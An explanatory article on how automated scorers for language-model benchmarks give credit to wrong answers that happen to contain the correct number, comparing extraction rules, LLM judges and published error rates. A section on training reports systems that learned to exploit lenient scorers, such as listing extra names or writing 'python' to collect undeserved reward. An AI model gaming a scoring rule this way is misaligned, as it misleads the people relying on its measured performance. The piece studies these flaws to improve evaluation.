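# Accidental credit in AI evaluations when a wrong solution contains the correct number

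## What accidental credit is

Accidental credit occurs when a program scoring a language model's response marks it correct because the right number appears somewhere in it, even though the solution is wrong. The term also covers responses that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of problems with known answers, and usually have a program count the correct responses, which makes large tests affordable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one where scoring happens without direct human judgement of each item.

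Suppose an evaluator asks a model how long it takes to drive 180 miles at 60 miles per hour. The model writes "180 ÷ 60 = 3", which is the answer in hours. It then divides by 60 again, as if converting minutes to hours, and concludes that the drive takes 0.05 hours. A program that looks for a 3 anywhere in the text marks the problem correct.

The response is everything the model wrote, and the final answer is the value it gives as its conclusion, 0.05 hours. The reference answer is the value the benchmark lists as correct, 3 hours. The scorer is the program, or sometimes a second model, that marks the response correct or incorrect. *Standard Scorers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, similarly describes a scorer as something that compares a model's output with a target and returns a score. One rule on that page accepts the target anywhere in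 the output and would pass the driving response, while another looks for the target at the end by default and would reject it.

A scorer produces a false positive when it marks a wrong response correct, and a false negative when it marks a correct response wrong. For example, a search for the digit 3 would produce a false negative if a model solved the driving problem but wrote "three hours". The two mistakes shift a score in opposite directions, and a single test can contain both. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) checked the scorer for IMO-AnswerBench, a Google DeepMind set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, against human graders on 800 solutions. The scorer passed 1 of the 275 solutions that the humans judged wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 that they judged right, so its count of correct solutions was 7 below theirs. Because that scorer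 is a language model instructed to find the final answer and compare its meaning with the reference answer, this result doesn't show how often a program that only searches the text for a number would pass wrong solutions.

The driving question can go four ways, and the mark depends on how much the scorer demands.

| Case | What the model might write | Scorer that looks for 3 anywhere | Scorer that compares the final answer | Grader that also demands valid reasoning |
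|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, valid reasoning | 180 ÷ 60 = 3, so 3 hours | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Right final answer, invalid reasoning | 180 has three digits, so 3 hours | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Wrong final answer, right value mentioned | 180 ÷ 60 = 3, then 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, so 0.05 hours | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Wrong final answer, right value absent | 180 × 60 = 10,800, so 10,800 hours | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

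Some responses are harder to classify. A model may reach its output limit after "180 ÷ 60 = 3" and never state a conclusion. The response then contains the reference answer but no final answer, and there is no way to know whether the model would have stopped at 3 or divided again. Units can also lead to accidental credit. If the model had converted its 0.05 hours into minutes, it would have concluded "3 minutes", which is the same wrong driving time but contains the correct number. A scorer that compares only numbers would accept that answer even if it checked only the final answer.

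### Accidental mentions and unsupported correct answers

An accidental mention is an appearance of the reference answer in a response whose final answer is different or missing, as in the 0.05-hour response. Giving credit for it is a scoring error under the benchmark's own standard, since nobody who sets a problem about driving times means to reward an answer of 0.05 hours. Recognizing the error doesn't require a theory of what reasoning is or how to test for it.

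Some studies have grading rules that exclude accidental credit. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study of whether the model Claude can write and edit the weights of other networks, grades free-text answers only on a final line in a fixed format. A correct name mentioned in the reasoning as a runner-up earns no credit, and a final line with two candidates counts as wrong. These answers are names, so the problem is not limited to arithmetic. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses a similar term. It examined 65 responses that passed a loose matching rule but failed an exact one, and labelled 29 of them accidental mentions.

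The response that counted the digits of 180 is instead an unsupported correct answer, because its final answer equals the reference answer but rests on invalid reasoning. Whether credit for it is a mistake depends on what the score is for. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Its example is people making claims about a model's mathematical reasoning based on a benchmark that measures its accuracy at answering maths problems. The digit-counting response is a success if the score is only meant to report how often a model ends on the right value, though one would not want to rely on its method for the next problem, but crediting it is an error if the score is meant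 to measure reasoning.

Luong and colleagues use a separate benchmark for each standard. IMO-AnswerBench scores the final answer. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems, some of which also have short answers, and a model earns credit only for correct and relevant reasoning steps. They justify the stricter test by noting that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that check solutions, applies both standards to the same response. Experts give each solution one label for whether the final answer matches the reference answer and another for whether sound reasoning leads to it. The digit-counting response would pass on the first label and fail on the second, while the 0.05-hour response would fail on both.

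The distinction also determines which repairs can work. A scorer that reliably finds the final answer and ignores the rest will stop crediting the 0.05-hour response. It will still credit an unsupported correct answer, because the final answer is right. To detect the missing support, a person or program has to read the working.

The literature uses "false positive" for both. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses it for a correct final answer that the model reached by a flawed path, that is, an unsupported correct answer. In the sense defined above, a false positive is a wrong response that the scorer marks correct. Two published false-positive rates may therefore measure different things, and a reader has to check which meaning each study uses before comparing them. Unless the text says otherwise, "wrong" below means that the final answer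 is wrong.

### The EasyMath benchmark

Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025) state the accidental-mention problem most directly in *EasyMath*, a benchmark of everyday mathematics for language models small enough for phone apps and chat assistants. The driving question is one of their examples, but the faulty response to it was invented for illustration. The benchmark's 13 categories run from basic arithmetic, fractions and percentages through word problems, geometry and trigonometry to multi-step reasoning and "edge cases", such as equations with no solution. Karki, Kamphuis and Frey wrote the questions and solutions by hand and avoided multiple choice, so a model has to produce an answer in its own words. They tested 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave them no worked examples in the prompt.

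The size of the benchmark has to be inferred from its scores. Every published percentage is a multiple of 2 in three categories, a multiple of 4 in eight, and a multiple of 10 in two. That pattern fits three categories of 50 questions, eight of 25 and two of 10, or 370 questions in all. This total is consistent with the results for the model SmolLM2-135M. Its category percentages convert to 89 correct responses, and 89 out of 370 is 24.05 per cent, which matches the average over questions that Karki and colleagues report.

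Their main results table averages over categories instead, which raises the same model's score to 28.77 per cent. It also gives more weight to questions in small categories. One extra mark in a category of 10 questions adds about 0.77 points to a model's overall score, compared with 0.15 points in a category of 50. One accidental mention of the correct number in basic arithmetic therefore raises the overall score as much as five in word problems.

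The EasyMath scorer extracts every mathematical expression it can find in a response and, in most categories, marks the response correct if any of them matches the reference answer. Karki and colleagues write that an evaluation should allow for, or at least analyse, cases where the right answer turns up by accident "even when the overall reasoning is incorrect". This wording could cover both a correct number mentioned in a response that reaches a wrong conclusion and a correct conclusion reached by bad reasoning. Their probability formula covers only the first case, for which they estimate a margin of roughly 1 to 2 percentage points on a score. They describe EasyMath as a test of practical mathematical reasoning, but its scoring can also credit correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

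### Why a few points matter

A margin of that size is harmless for many purposes, but it matters when comparing models with similar scores. EasyMath scores run from 1.85 to 95.69 per cent, so nobody will confuse the models at the two ends. But when the 23 models are ranked by score, 11 of the 22 gaps between one model and the next are smaller than 2 points. Much larger models can also be close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the leading models of four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a chess-style rating. That rating comes from human votes, so number-matching cannot have distorted it, but it indicates how little separates models that people want to rank.

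Accidental credit can reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy if the scorer credits a larger share of the weaker model's wrong responses. Suppose one model truly gets 80 per cent of problems right and another gets 78. If the scorer credits 5 per cent of each model's wrong responses, the observed accuracies, meaning the shares it marks correct, will be 81 and 79.1 per cent. Both are too high, but the better model is still ahead. If the scorer instead credits 2 per cent of the better model's wrong responses and 15 per cent of the weaker one's, the observed accuracies will be 80.4 and 81.3 per cent, which puts the weaker model ahead.

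There is good evidence that lenient scoring can inflate some systems' scores much more than others'. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a trained component that chose among candidate answers. The first scoring rule accepted any answer that contained the right name, and the component's training labels came from the same rule, so it learned to prefer long candidates that listed several names. Under a strict rule, the system's score on one test fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while competing systems' scores moved by only a few points. This is an extreme case, because training had pushed the system towards the answers that the rule over-credited. An ordinary model that was not trained with the scoring rule would not have been pushed in this way.

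A milder form needs no training. Until October 2026, the public leaderboard of *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Taiwan, took a model's answer from a marked box if there was one. Otherwise it used a looser search, which could accept any option letter in the text. A model that always used the box was therefore scored more strictly than one that never did. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria for every model they compare. The leaderboard did use one procedure for every model, but that procedure still favored models that ignored the requested format.

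Even at the same rate, accidental credit raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, because only wrong responses can receive it. If 5 per cent of wrong responses receive credit, a model that truly gets 20 per cent of problems right gains 4 points, and one that gets 95 per cent right gains a quarter of a point. This narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models, which is a particular problem on a benchmark for small models.

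Accidental credit is only one reason that evaluation results depend on the scoring rule. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) took one fixed set of responses to GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and obtained accuracies of 90.37, 87.87 and 54.59 per cent by changing only the rule for finding the answer. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) scored twelve models on the same 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first with strict matching and then with a second model as judge. Under the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first and LLaMA-3.3-70B dropped from third to tenth. Strict matching depends heavily on format, so much of that movement may come from right answers that it failed to recognise. In a hand check of 28 items from a pilot run, the judge's only errors were to give credit to responses with sound intermediate work and a wrong final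 answer.

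## How scorers come to credit a wrong solution

Most scorers extract an answer from the model's output, then check whether it equals the reference answer. Either step can credit a wrong solution. Extraction may pick up a number the model never gave as its final answer, or the comparison may treat two different values as equal. When a wrong solution mentions the correct number by accident, the error occurs in extraction, because any sound comparison will accept that number.

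### The main scoring rules

Here are four short responses to the driving question, whose reference answer is 3 hours. The first three wrongly conclude that the drive takes 0.05 hours, and the last is right but doesn't follow the usual formats. Square brackets stand for the box that many mathematics prompts require around the final answer.

- **Boxed step:** "180 ÷ 60 = [3]. Then 3 ÷ 60 = [0.05]. The answer is 0.05 hours."
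- **Added conversion:** "The answer is [0.05] hours, or [3] minutes."
- **Withdrawn answer:** "The answer is 3, but that is in minutes. In hours it is [0.05]."
- **Plain sentence:** "The drive takes 3 hours, or 180 minutes."

| Rule | Boxed step (wrong) | Added conversion (wrong) | Withdrawn answer (wrong) | Plain sentence (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match anywhere in the response | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
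| Last number | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Number after "the answer is" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| Last box | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Any box | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Language model as judge, if it makes no mistakes | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

Matching anywhere credits all three wrong responses, and it would credit any other response that contains a 3. If the program searches the raw text instead of whole numbers, the 3 in 35 or 0.3 also counts as a match. The rule is attractive because it is simple and rarely misses a right answer in the expected notation.

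Taking the last number as the answer relies on the model ending with its conclusion. It fails when the model adds another number afterwards, such as a conversion into minutes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule for multiple-choice questions, which takes the last single capital letter. In one response, the rule counted the C in a unit of measurement as option C.

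A rule of this kind also extracts an answer from a response that never gave one. Jo and colleagues cut responses off at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 6.2 per cent of the model Qwen3-8B's responses stopped before the reasoning trace ended. The last-letter rule marked 42.1 per cent of these unfinished responses correct, adding about 2.6 percentage points to the model's score. Some of them had probably settled on the right option before the cut-off, but random guessing among four options would have scored 25 per cent.

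A scorer that looks for a phrase such as "the answer is" scores a statement that the model presents as its answer, but the model may later retract it. Jo and colleagues' rules use the last match in the response to catch corrections, which works only if the model repeats the phrase when it corrects itself. They also found that phrase rules make errors on questions that ask for the incorrect option. The reasoning trace may discuss which options are correct, and the rule may pick up one of those.

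A box marks the final answer more clearly than a phrase does, if the model boxes nothing else. A scorer that accepts any box gives the model one chance per box, so a model that habitually boxes intermediate results gets extra credit. Scoring only the last box avoids crediting the boxed step, but the solution with the added conversion still gets credit because the scorer compares 3 with 3 and ignores the units.

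A language model acting as judge can read the whole response, including units, and does not require a fixed format. Its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a search pattern, and some judges make far more of them than others.

The widely used evaluation tools leave much of this choice to whoever sets up the test, so readers can't tell how a benchmark was scored from the tool's name alone. Lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks, compares strings and lets each task add its own search patterns. Jo and colleagues took two of their rules from it: "strict-match", which looks for a set phrase, and "flexible-extract", which takes a candidate from near the end of the text. Inspect can also match either anywhere in the text or at the end. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library that extracts and compares mathematical answers, looks by default for LaTeX, the notation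 in which boxes are written, but users can switch it to plain expressions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested both settings on the same answers, all equivalent to the reference answer, and the two settings scored 49.9 per cent of them differently.

### EasyMath's pipeline

EasyMath's scorer combines a match anywhere in the response with a generous comparison. It rewrites each expression that it finds in a standard notation, so that √x becomes sqrt(x), and then has four ways to match it with the reference answer:

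1. comparing the two as text
2. comparing their numerical values
3. using the algebra program SymPy to test whether they are equivalent
4. checking whether their difference simplifies to zero

One successful check is enough to earn credit. Karki and colleagues use strict matching for basic arithmetic, order of operations, large numbers, and exponents and roots, and flexible equivalence checks for most other categories. Their strict matching limits which forms of the answer count but accepts the answer anywhere in the response, so an accidental mention can earn credit in these categories too.

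The equivalence checks make accidental credit even easier because the scorer extracts expressions as well as single numbers. In the driving question, "180/60" equals 3, so a response that sets up the division but miscalculates it could match without containing the number 3 on its own. One of the benchmark's sample questions asks the model to simplify x⁵/x². A symbolic check is meant to count that expression as equal to the answer, x³, so a model could get credit by copying the question.

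The scores of some very weak models fit this explanation. Pythia-70M got none of the 10 basic arithmetic questions right but 10 of the 50 questions on algebraic expressions. The larger Pythia-410M got none of those 50, however, so copying is at most a partial explanation, and we can't tell from the scores alone how Pythia-70M got its marks.

The edge-case category has its own rule, which requires only that the word "undefined" appear in the response. A sample question asks the model to solve 0x = 5 and tells it to respond with "Undefined" if it can't answer. If the check ignores case, a model that repeats the instruction and then answers x = 0 gets credit. So does a model that writes "undefined" whenever it is stuck. A model that answers "no solution", which describes this equation better, gets no credit.

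SmolLM2-135M scored 7 out of 10 on the edge cases, while the larger SmolLM2-360M scored 3. Those seven marks account for 5.4 of the 28.77 points in SmolLM2-135M's overall score. Karki and colleagues then trained it further on word problems. After two passes through the training data, its accuracy over all questions rose from 24.05 to 36.49 per cent, but its edge-case score dropped to zero. Ten questions are very few, and the model may have learned to always produce a number. Even so, it is unlikely that the model could originally solve seven of these problems and lost that ability entirely while improving at mathematics. The original score more likely reflects how often the model wrote one particular word.

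Comparing numerical values carries a separate risk because the program must allow for rounding. Xin tested four checkers on wrong answers made by adding or subtracting one from known reference answers. One checker accepted any value within 0.01 per cent of the reference, so it would pass 10,801 when the reference was 10,800. It accepted 206 of the 1,287 wrong answers, including every one with a reference of 10,000 or more and none with a lower reference. The other three checkers rejected them all, so the fault lies in one setting and is easy to repair.

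### Correct answers that strict rules miss

A stricter rule reduces accidental credit but rejects more right answers, which can distort a score much more than accidental credit does. This probably happened in Karki and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, where all six models they ran on GSM8K scored 0 per cent. They instead take the scores as a sign that GSM8K is too difficult for small models.

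The difficulty of the problems can't explain the zeros. One of the six models, AceMath-1.5B, scored 95.69 per cent on EasyMath and 34 per cent on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. A model that solves a third of MATH-500 should solve at least some school word problems. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the expected order for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and 64.6 per cent on MATH-500. Karki and colleagues don't name the extraction rule behind the zeros, but a rule that required a format these models didn't use would produce them.

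Jo and colleagues got near-zero scores from much stronger models this way. They ran five reasoning models on GSM8K and changed how the scorer found the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 models.

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
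| Strict-match | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible-extract | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Wider range of "answer is" phrases | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Model states its answer again | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

The extraction rule changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. R1-Qwen3-8B ranks first under flexible-extract, more than 50 points ahead of Qwen3-32B, but fourth under the rule that matches a wider range of phrases.

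The strict pattern that Jo and colleagues print for multiple-choice questions helps explain how a rule can miss so many answers. It requires a capital T in "The", so it doesn't match "So the answer is B." It also drops the last character of the line, which is meant to be a full stop, so it captures nothing if the model writes "The answer is B" without one.

The bottom row of the table comes from Answer Regeneration, a method proposed by Jo and colleagues. It gives the model its own response, adds the word "Answer:", and scores the short reply. On GSM8K, people checked cases in which this method and a conventional rule disagreed. Regeneration was right in 16.3 per cent of them and the rule in 6.1 per cent, so neither was right in most of the disputed cases.

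The method also gives the model that restates the answer a second attempt at the problem, which could hide a wrong conclusion in the original response. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8 per cent when it restated its own answers and 72.5 per cent when Qwen3-8B restated them. Qwen3-8B may have been better at finding R1-Llama-8B's conclusions, but it may also have corrected some wrong ones.

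Other measurements suggest that rule-based checkers reject a smaller but still substantial share of right answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to problems from four mathematics datasets. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. It was lowest for a checker that mostly compares strings. The other two, including Math-Verify, can also interpret LaTeX. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

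Trivial differences in how an answer is written can affect its score more than mathematical ones. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and found that the four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewritten versions. With Math-Verify's default setting, 93 per cent of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures don't convert directly into lost points on a benchmark.

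Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, report an audit closer to ordinary use, which found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. They also cite evidence that answer extraction alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. That is far less than the swings Jo and colleagues found on GSM8K, but several times the 1 to 2 points that Karki and colleagues allow for accidental mentions.

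### How often checkers accept wrong answers

Huang and colleagues' three checkers accepted very few wrong answers. Their precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on general science. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result on MATH-500, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

A checker with high precision can still have a high false-positive rate when a strong model gives few wrong responses. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are right, while the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that are accepted. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets for the checkers, Math-Verify had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If 80 of 100 responses are right, it accepts about 70 of them and 0.9 wrong ones, which is 4 per cent of the 20 wrong responses.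 If 95 are right, the same precision and recall imply that it accepts about 20 per cent of the 5 wrong ones.

The other reason is that the labels judged extracted answers, not full responses. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, and the prompt gave it the question, the reference answer and an extracted answer. Its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples, but the human annotators worked from the same instructions. If the reference answer was 3 and a program had extracted an intermediate 3 from a response that concluded 0.05, GPT-4o would have approved it. The test therefore shows that the comparison step rarely accepts a wrong value, but it can't detect an accidental mention that the extraction step has already let through.

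Language models acting as judges tend instead to accept too many wrong responses, though they vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite one that produced 33.6 per cent false positives and 16.2 per cent false negatives on MATH-500. They also cite a model trained to score mathematics that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. The judge for IMO-AnswerBench did far better than either. These figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the judges.

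Judges can disagree widely even on identical responses. Jo and colleagues had five models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. One judge put its accuracy at 3.1 per cent, another at 93.9 per cent, and the other three between 47 and 50 per cent. A human check of 100 outputs confirmed that the most generous judge was biased towards marking answers correct and the harshest towards marking them incorrect.

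A common compromise is to use a judge only for answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This recovers some right answers, but most of the answers the judge receives are wrong. In Huang and colleagues' data, only about 17 per cent of them were right. Qwen2.5-7B's precision on these answers averaged 0.84, so about one in six of those it accepted was wrong. The best judge trained for the task reached 0.90.

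### When training rewards the scoring rule's mistakes

A system trained on a scorer's verdicts can learn to favor answers that the scorer wrongly accepts. This happened to the question-answering system in *Don't Pick a Winner* that lost almost 30 points under a strict rule. One of its components was trained to estimate the probability that each candidate answer is correct. The training labels came from a lenient rule that accepted a list of names if any of them matched, so each extra name in a candidate answer raised its chance of being labeled "correct".

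The stricter rule that replaced it first checks whether an answer contains a list or runs to more than four words. If so, a language model that isn't given the reference answer reduces it to the one name given as the final answer. The result counts as correct if it equals the reference name, contains that name and at most three other words, or is itself part of the name. This still allows some partial matches, so "not Paris" would match "Paris", but adding more names no longer helps.

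The same project ran into the opposite error in a later test, where the scorer kept only the first item of any list. This lowered the scores of two baselines that used Llama-3.1-8B and often answered with lists. Scores were the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. One baseline scored −70.2 under the first-item rule and −40.2 when the scorer considered the whole answer. The other scored −85.1 and −38.3. Every other method's score changed by at most 0.2 points.

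Experiments that plant a fault in the scorer show when a model will learn to exploit it. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the scorer for arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound scorer. When the scorer instead wrongly rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. When a fault gave the undeserved reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

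## Where the correct number in a wrong solution comes from

Sometimes the correct number in a wrong solution comes from the problem, and sometimes it comes from the model's own work. An evaluator can check whether a question contains its own answer before running any model, but has to read the responses to find answers that a model worked out and then abandoned.

Karki and colleagues allow for two sources, values in the problem statement and intermediate values in a typical solution, but there are several others. In the driving question, for example, the response that ends on 0.05 hours contains the correct answer, 3, which is neither in the question nor an intermediate value.

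### Numbers from the problem and its solution

Suppose Tom has 6 apples, buys 4 and gives 4 away, and the question is how many he has left. The answer is 6. A model that skips the last step may write "Tom has 6 apples and buys 4, so he has 10". Its final answer is wrong, but a search for 6 in its solution succeeds because the model restated how many apples Tom started with.

Most worked solutions begin by restating the numbers in the problem. If one of those numbers equals the reference answer, a scorer that accepts a match anywhere in the response will pass almost every wrong solution that shows its working. The same scorer will fail a response that contains only a wrong number.

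Karki and colleagues estimate a chance of about 5 per cent that a word problem's text contains its answer, and a zero chance for pure computation problems. Both figures are judgements, and the zero can't hold in general, since the answer to "What is 12 minus 6?" appears in the question. A program could count such problems in any benchmark by comparing each reference answer with the numbers in the question. Karki and colleagues ran a similar comparison, but the average they report combines its results with their estimates for each category.

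Of the eleven printed sample problems, nine have numerical answers, and none of those answers appears in its question. A model could earn credit by copying on the other two, the x⁵/x² and "Undefined" questions. Eleven examples are too few to estimate a rate for the benchmark.

A correct intermediate step can also produce the reference answer. Say a cook has 3 rows of 4 eggs, uses half of them and then buys 6 more. The number of eggs goes from 12 to 6 and back to 12, which is the reference answer. A model that leaves out the purchase writes "3 × 4 = 12, and half of 12 is 6, so the cook has 6 eggs", and the scorer finds the 12 in the first step.

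When a scorer compares only numbers, an intermediate result matches the correct answer only by coincidence, because the later steps have to cancel out. A scorer that accepts equivalent expressions can match any line of a correct simplification, because every line equals the answer. One EasyMath sample asks the model to divide 3/4 by 1/2. If a model writes "3/4 × 2 = 6/4 = 2/3", its final answer is wrong, but 6/4 equals the reference answer of 3/2 and could pass EasyMath's equivalence check.

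### Results that the model abandons

A model can also reach the correct answer and keep calculating, as when it divides 3 hours by 60. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes similar cases from an experiment in which models had to write the reasoning behind a given wrong answer. In one, the model correctly derived 18 and then changed the calculation to get 36. In another, it correctly found 10 and then, without giving a reason, subtracted to get 4. Because the models had to end on the wrong answer, these cases don't show how often this happens in an ordinary test.

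Wrong solutions can contain the correct answer in ordinary tests, even on easy questions. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 reasoning models, which write a long trace before the final answer. The 422 questions were so simple that four small models without such traces answered them correctly every time, yet one reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged only 81.5 per cent. Another model then sorted the wrong responses by whether the trace mentioned the correct answer, which is a direct test for accidental mentions. In one example, a model reached the correct answer but abandoned it through excessive checking, and in another, a model rejected the correct answer after it appeared in the trace.

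The correct number can be a candidate that the model considers and rejects. Asked for the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a model might write "The roots are 2 and 3, and the larger one is 2". A grader that searches for 3 would mark this response correct.

Models sometimes reject a correct answer they are given. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted complete correct solutions into models' reasoning on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, phrased as if the model had written them. The models often doubted or discarded the solution, and some went on to a wrong answer. On one problem, a model returned to the inserted answer, 315, only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, and partly because of "the time I have". A scorer that searched the full trace for the correct number would have passed every response,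 including those that ended with a wrong answer.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured how much undeserved credit responses can earn by naming the correct answer while rejecting it. Tran asked models short factual questions, selected the wrong answers that the models repeated when asked again, and then gave the models the correct answer. The main scorer accepted any response that contained the correct name as whole words, so, as Tran points out, it would pass "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer is Hopper.

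This mattered most for the model Mistral-7B, which tended to repeat the suggested name inside a longer sentence, sometimes to reject it. On 139 questions, when the user simply stated the answer, the scorer marked 72 per cent of the model's responses correct, while a language model that read the responses in full marked 55 per cent correct. When the user presented the answer as a retrieved note, the scorer marked 71 per cent correct and the language model 25 per cent. If the language model's marking is right, about two thirds of the credit the scorer gave in that condition was undeserved.

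These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary benchmark would produce, because the correct answer was in the prompt, as it is in the apple problem. Mistral may also be unusual. Tran looked for rejected answers in the other models' responses only by searching for negations, so the study can't show how common the problem is among them.

### Hedges and stray matches

A model that is asked for 15 per cent of 80 may reply "12 or 15". The reply contains the correct number, 12, but gives no single final answer. A scorer that accepts any match gives it full credit. It would reject "between 10 and 15", which also hedges but doesn't contain 12. The scorer therefore rewards listing candidate answers, as the system in *Don't Pick a Winner* learned to do with names.

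A search of the raw text would also find the correct answer, 56, inside 156 if a model worked out 7 × 8 as 156. Extracting complete numbers prevents this, but the scorer can still match a number unrelated to the calculation. For example, a response to the driving question with the heading "Step 3" contains the number 3. Such matches are most likely when the correct answer is a small whole number.

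*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* tested whether feeding the internal states of one small language model into another helped the second model answer questions about a short text. No response matched a reference answer exactly, so all credit came from looser rules. The audit of 65 responses found 29 accidental mentions, 31 stray matches, and only 5 answers that were correct but wordy. In a stray match, which the study calls substring noise, the reference answer matches part of something else, as "Iran" would match "Tirana".

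So 60 of the 65 did not deserve credit, but this is a poor guide to other evaluations. The models were very weak: even without any interference, the receiving model got less than 10 per cent of the questions right under a lenient rule that looked for the answer as a whole word. There were few correct responses to credit, which makes the undeserved share look large. The reference answers were also short pieces of text, and numbers may match by accident more or less often than words do.

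The sample probably exaggerates substring noise. The study's published commands suggest that the audit took at most five responses from each results file, which would give equal weight to experiments that broke the model and those that left it intact. Without interference, the raw-text search passed 41 of 396 responses and the whole-word rule passed 35, so roughly 6 of the 41 were noise. When the experiment replaced the receiving model's internal states, the search passed an average of 4 responses and the whole-word rule passed 1.

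The labels are uncertain too, because a set of rules assigned them. A separate check matched the rules' labels for all 10 responses it covered, but this would happen about a third of the time even if the rules mislabelled one response in ten.

The study used whole-word matching as its main lenient measure. This excludes matches inside longer words or numbers, but not accidental mentions, which are usually whole words.

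### Why long reasoning traces raise the risk

A longer trace contains more numbers and gives the model more chances to reach the correct answer and then abandon it. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, found that reasoning models typically write more on questions they get wrong, which are the ones at risk of accidental credit. This held whatever the model's size or maker. One model hit the 32,000-token limit in 13 per cent of evaluations, which can leave a response without a final answer.

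The length of the trace matters only if the scorer receives it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave their scorer only the text after the trace. An evaluation that also gives the scorer the trace is much more exposed to accidental credit.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, come close to directly counting how often wrong traces contain the correct answer. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 500 problems of MATH-500, first at full precision and then after applying several methods of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

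GPT-5 sorted each wrong response into one of four types. In one type, the tested model reaches the correct solution in its trace but doesn't commit to it. The researchers adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the original model and three heavily quantized versions, with trace lengths averaged over all responses.

| Version of the model | Trace length (tokens) | Wrong responses | Reached the correct answer first | Share of wrong responses |
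|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 5,200 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 6,800 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit | 8,000 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 23,400 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The share rises with the length of the traces, but quantization also damages a model in other ways. A second experiment gives better evidence that the extra deliberation is part of the cause. Lotfi and colleagues made the model less likely to write words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". For the AWQ version, this cut the average trace to 12,900 tokens and the number of wrong responses to 194. In 58 of these, the model had reached the correct answer before giving a wrong one, which lowered the share from 52 to 30 per cent.

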